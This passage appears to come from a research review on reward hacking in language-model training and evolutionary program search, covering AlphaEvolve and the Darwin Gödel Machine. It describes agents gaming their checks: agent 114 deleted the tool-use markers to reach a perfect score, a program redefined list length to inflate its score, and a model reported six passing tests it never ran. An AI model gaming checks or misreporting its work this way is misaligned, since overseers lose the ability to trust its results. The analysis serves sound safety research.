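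Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a pure case of this kind, in which an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work and the evaluation measures only some of them. Suppose two qualities matter equally to the designer, but the evaluation makes the measured one count twice as much as the other for the agent. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of 50%. Wang and Huang assume that the agent's ability never changes, so it would return to an even split as soon as the evaluation covered both qualities equally. Because of that assumption, we can't use their proof to determine whether real training damages a skill.

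Wu and Tang's results give the objection some support. Training with the exploit cut Phi-4-mini's LeetCode score by 92% relative to training without it, but cut its HumanEval score by only 16% and its MBPP score by 8%. If the model had forgotten how to program, it should have done badly on all three. It may have learned to write throwaway code whenever a problem looked like those in training. But LeetCode's medium and hard problems are also harder than most HumanEval and MBPP exercises, so the model could have lost only its more advanced skills.

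Wu and Tang's tables leave out the scores from before training, so we can't tell whether hacking made Phi-4-mini lose or stop using a skill it already had, or kept it from learning one. The first would be true if the model could already solve 12% of the LeetCode problems, and the second if it started at 1%. In Deng and colleagues' ordinary run, the model clearly lost the skill or stopped using it, because the same model had earlier solved half of the problems. But a true reward of zero only describes the model's behavior, so the skill might still be recoverable.

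A better test would be to close the loophole after the model has learned to hack and then continue training. If the model matched a clean run in far fewer steps than a fresh copy needs, it probably kept most of the skill, whereas if it needed just as many, the skill was gone or never developed. Khalifa and colleagues' penalties come close to such a test, since true reward recovered under them, but the penalties were in place from the start of reinforcement learning.

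A model that has a skill but doesn't use it may also gradually lose it, as in the two-action example of the previous section.

The objection is weakest for problems that a model almost never solves. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 honest attempts and trains on groups of 16 attempts. About one group in 63 then contains a solution, which gets an advantage of 3.87 if the other 15 attempts fail. Now suppose half of the model's attempts are successful hacks. Only half are then honest, so solutions appear half as often. In a group with one solution, eight hacks and seven failures, the solution has an advantage of only 0.88, and so does each hack. Overall, training pushes the model towards the solution about one-ninth as strongly as before.

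## Programs evolved by language models

Some evolutionary systems use a language model without training it. The model writes changes to a program, a test scores the result, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs to change next. A hack can take over the population of programs, but the model can still program as well as before because its weights don't change. In the previous section, training on a hack did change the model's weights, so the hack could replace a skill stored in them.

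### How AlphaEvolve changes a program

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind developed, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluation function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function. Its loop has five steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs in its database as parents and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
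3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. If the program works and scores well enough, AlphaEvolve stores it in the database.
5. It picks new parents and starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluation function as the fitness function. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve can divide its programs into islands, which are groups that evolve side by side, or use MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists program length and code complexity among the measurements it uses to tell programs apart. These measurements do little to protect honest programs, because a hack can easily have the same length as an honest program and so compete with it for the same MAP-Elites cell.

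A language model can make several coordinated changes in one edit, whereas a mutation in Avida changed a single instruction. A model that understands the problem might write the whole five-step calculation at once, without needing the steps to coincide by chance, so the skill would depend much less on rewarded stepping stones. But a model that knows how programs work may also fool the evaluation function in ways that random mutation almost never would.

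### Hacks in mathematicians' experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Reward hacks were frequent, but the study doesn't count them, even though the researchers logged every evaluation function and the programs that each experiment produced. We therefore can't tell whether hacks affected a few per cent of the experiments or most of them.

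One mathematician's search produced a program that defined its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. In earlier tests inside the company, programs returned an unexpected type of data that caused the evaluation function to wrongly give a high score. Both are cases of what Nilsen calls reward-input tampering.

Suppose a mathematician wants to find as many points as possible that satisfy some rule. The evaluation function checks each point, then calls the list's length method to get the score. The best legitimate program has found 60 points. Another program returns ten valid points in a list whose length method returns one million, so it scores one million. A legitimate program that finds 61 points now ranks far below it, even though 61 would be an advance. The mathematician can close this loophole by having the evaluation function count the points as it checks them.

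AlphaEvolve's interface offers two safeguards before a run. Users can test the setup on a small scale and inspect the resulting scores and pictures. A "critique agent", a language model with a prompt about hacks the developers had already encountered, also looks for weaknesses in the setup. The study, which comes from the company that built the system, reports that the agent was effective at identifying common hacks before the search began. It gives no figures for how many hacks the agent caught or missed, and describes the evidence for such aids as limited.

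New hacks still commonly emerged during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians usually started with a short run, checked the output, corrected the setup and tried again before starting a run of several days. Sims and Krcah patched their setups in the same way, but here the critique agent can pass on lessons from earlier hacks to new users. The agent's list of known hacks, like the frozen parasites in Avida, doesn't respond to the current population's behavior.

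The study doesn't establish whether hacks kept searches from finding real solutions. It doesn't report how often a search solved the problem after finding a hack, or how often a hack replaced a legitimate program that had appeared first.

In one search, AlphaEvolve got stuck without cheating. The user wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a solution with the obvious number of cuts, or one fewer with a hint, but then the score no longer showed whether new ideas brought it closer to a better solution. The user considered giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but pointed out that a solution for 99% of the edges can look very different from one for all of them, so partial credit could be deceptive. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete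 designs while still ranking complete ones first.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In AlphaEvolve, the programs that evolve are separate from the system that changes them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead evolved coding agents that change their own code. Each agent is a language model with fixed weights, together with the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks.

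The system starts with one simple agent and stores its descendants in an archive. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
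5. If the new agent can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent.

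The next table compares the system with three reduced versions after 80 rounds. SWE-bench contains problems from real software projects, and Polyglot contains programming tasks in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before evolution | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
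| Archive, always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved, but it had to continue from the latest agent even when the last change had made it worse. The version that always changes the best agent so far is a fairer test of stepping stones, because it can ignore bad changes. It still ended about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench. In the full system, two ancestors of the final best agent scored below their parents, and a search that always continued from the best agent so far would not have built on them.

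The Polyglot difference is less certain. It is based on 50 tasks, of which the full system's best agent solved 19 (38%) and the agent it was compared with solved 15 (30%). On the whole benchmark, the full system's best agent solved 30.7%, probably because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7%, but report no repeated runs of the reduced versions. A single run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

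The gains on SWE-bench seem to be real improvements in programming. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no hard-coded answers, although the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best agent scored 59.5%. The gains on Polyglot transferred less well. With two other language models, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point more than the first agent.

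### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in the agents. When its input became very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to its record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool instead of using it. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them completely, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

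In 150 rounds, the search produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and reduced the fault. Its ancestors had first improved how they recorded tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the initial agent, but it had not solved the problem. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could not detect the fault.

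A language model may have made the change to tidy up the code rather than to cheat. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents. The change would have raised the score whatever the reason for it. However, hacks were more common when the agents could see the checking functions, which suggests that knowing about the check helped produce some of them.

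The archive kept both the hack (agent 114) and an honest design (agent 96). If the agents are numbered in order of appearance, agent 96 came first, so the hack can't have blocked the way to it. The hack scored higher but couldn't displace agent 96, because the archive doesn't delete working agents. Zhang and colleagues report no honest agent with a score of 2.0 and no descendant of the hack that repaired the fault. So there is no evidence that the archive helped the search get past this shortcut, although it did help the search get past drops in score on the coding tasks.

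The rule for choosing parents may also have kept the hack from spreading. On the coding benchmarks, an agent with a perfect score can't become a parent, since it has no failures to learn from. If the same rule applied here, agent 114 had no descendants. A hack that scored 1.9 could have become a parent, but it would have been only slightly more likely to be chosen than agent 96. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and if neither agent had children yet, its selection weight would be 0.99 and agent 96's would be 0.97. A search that always changed the best agent would have continued only from the hack, even with every agent without the hack still in the archive, so an archive helps only if the search goes back to lower-scoring agents.

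The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This could favour a weak agent that leads to strong ones, but it could also favour an agent whose descendants get their scores by hacking.

### What the designer wants and what the search rewards

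Agent 114 exploited a difference between what Zhang and colleagues wanted and what their score rewarded. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can come apart in this way:

- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including safety.
- The explicit incentives are the selection pressure that the algorithm actually applies.
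- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves pursue, if they are able to learn.

In the search that produced agent 114, the ideal objective was an agent that doesn't invent tool results, and the explicit incentive was a score that depended on the markers. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so evolution couldn't change any incentives the model had acquired in training. Zhang and colleagues would therefore have to correct the score or protect the markers.

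Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the first two are harder to match in open-ended search. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy directly. In open-ended search, the designer often rewards something that seems likely to lead to good results eventually, such as novelty or survival. Their main example is biological evolution, which produced human intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction rather than intelligence itself.

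Humans also have incentives of their own. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. People also use birth control, which works against reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues think such differences can be good, because much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, goes beyond what evolution rewarded. This is a reasonable objection to insisting that agents always pursue exactly what the search rewarded. But designers can take little reassurance from it, because agents that abandon the explicit incentives could move away from the ideal objective as easily as towards it.

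### Finding some designs without ever producing others

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test called "selective discovery", in which a search has to reach desirable results without producing undesirable ones. One version uses MAP-Elites to evolve images, with one cell for each kind of object a neural network can recognise. The algorithm receives lists of wanted and unwanted cells and can choose which cells produce offspring. It succeeds if it gets high scores in all the wanted cells without ever producing a high-scoring image in an unwanted one.

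The test would measure how often a search needs an undesirable result as a stepping stone. As described in the first section, good images of one class often had ancestors in seemingly unrelated classes, and some of those ancestors could be in unwanted cells. The search could still use poor images from those cells, because the test forbids only high-scoring ones, but it might need more intermediate steps.

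In a simpler version, novelty search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the usual way to find out whether a behaviour is dangerous is to test it. If 10% of new behaviours crash, the chance of testing 1,000 without a crash is practically zero. If a filter catches 99% of the dangerous behaviours beforehand, an average of one in every 1,000 proposals still crashes, so the chance of avoiding every crash over 1,000 proposals is about 37%. A stricter filter would raise that chance but would probably also reject more harmless behaviours, including some that the search could have built on.

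Ecoffet and colleagues propose the test as a research project and report no results. A later benchmark of this kind would be most informative if it compared each filter with an unrestricted search, so that researchers could see how many wanted designs each filter had kept the search from finding.

### What tighter limits would remove

In *Position*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research has to come before open-ended AI is deployed. They define a system as open-ended if its products remain both novel and learnable. The products are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always find some later ones harder to predict. So even if the current products pass a safety check, that guarantees little about future ones.

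The products of a search are learnable if an observer who keeps studying them predicts later ones better than one who stopped earlier. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether people can keep up with the search. Researchers can read through an archive of about 150 coding agents, but AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent system whose community registry of add-on skills reportedly grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This suggests that security can fall behind rapid growth, but doesn't show that it must. The trade-off is also doubtful when a hack competes with the intended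 skill. In the experiments on LeetCode problems, penalising every hack led to more solved problems, so safety and skill improved together.

Their proposals include keeping a search close to behaviours already known to be safe and limiting how much each new product may differ from the last. They acknowledge the objection that such limits could be "overly restrictive" and undermine the benefits of open-ended search, but reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions on development. This moderates their position, but how much any particular limit would hinder a search still has to be tested.

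Some evidence suggests that removing candidates can considerably hinder the search. In Avida, populations that could not undergo harmful mutations reached lower fitness than those that could. The best coding agent on SWE-bench likewise had ancestors that scored below their parents. Both cases concern low scores rather than dangerous behaviour, but a safety limit would have the same side effect, because removing a candidate also removes its potential descendants.

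Limiting the size of changes might hinder intended solutions more than hacks. Redefining the length of a list takes only a few lines of code, as did removing the markers. An intended solution may need many coordinated changes, and a language model can skip the unrewarded intermediates by making those changes together. If a limit forces it to make them one at a time, each partial version must again survive selection.

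Narrower limits can avoid much of this loss. Zhang and colleagues could have rejected any agent that no longer wrote the markers. This would have removed agent 114 but kept agent 96 in the archive, provided that agent 96 still wrote them. Banning any change to the code that records tool use would also have stopped agent 114, but it would have ruled out the better records from which agent 96 developed.
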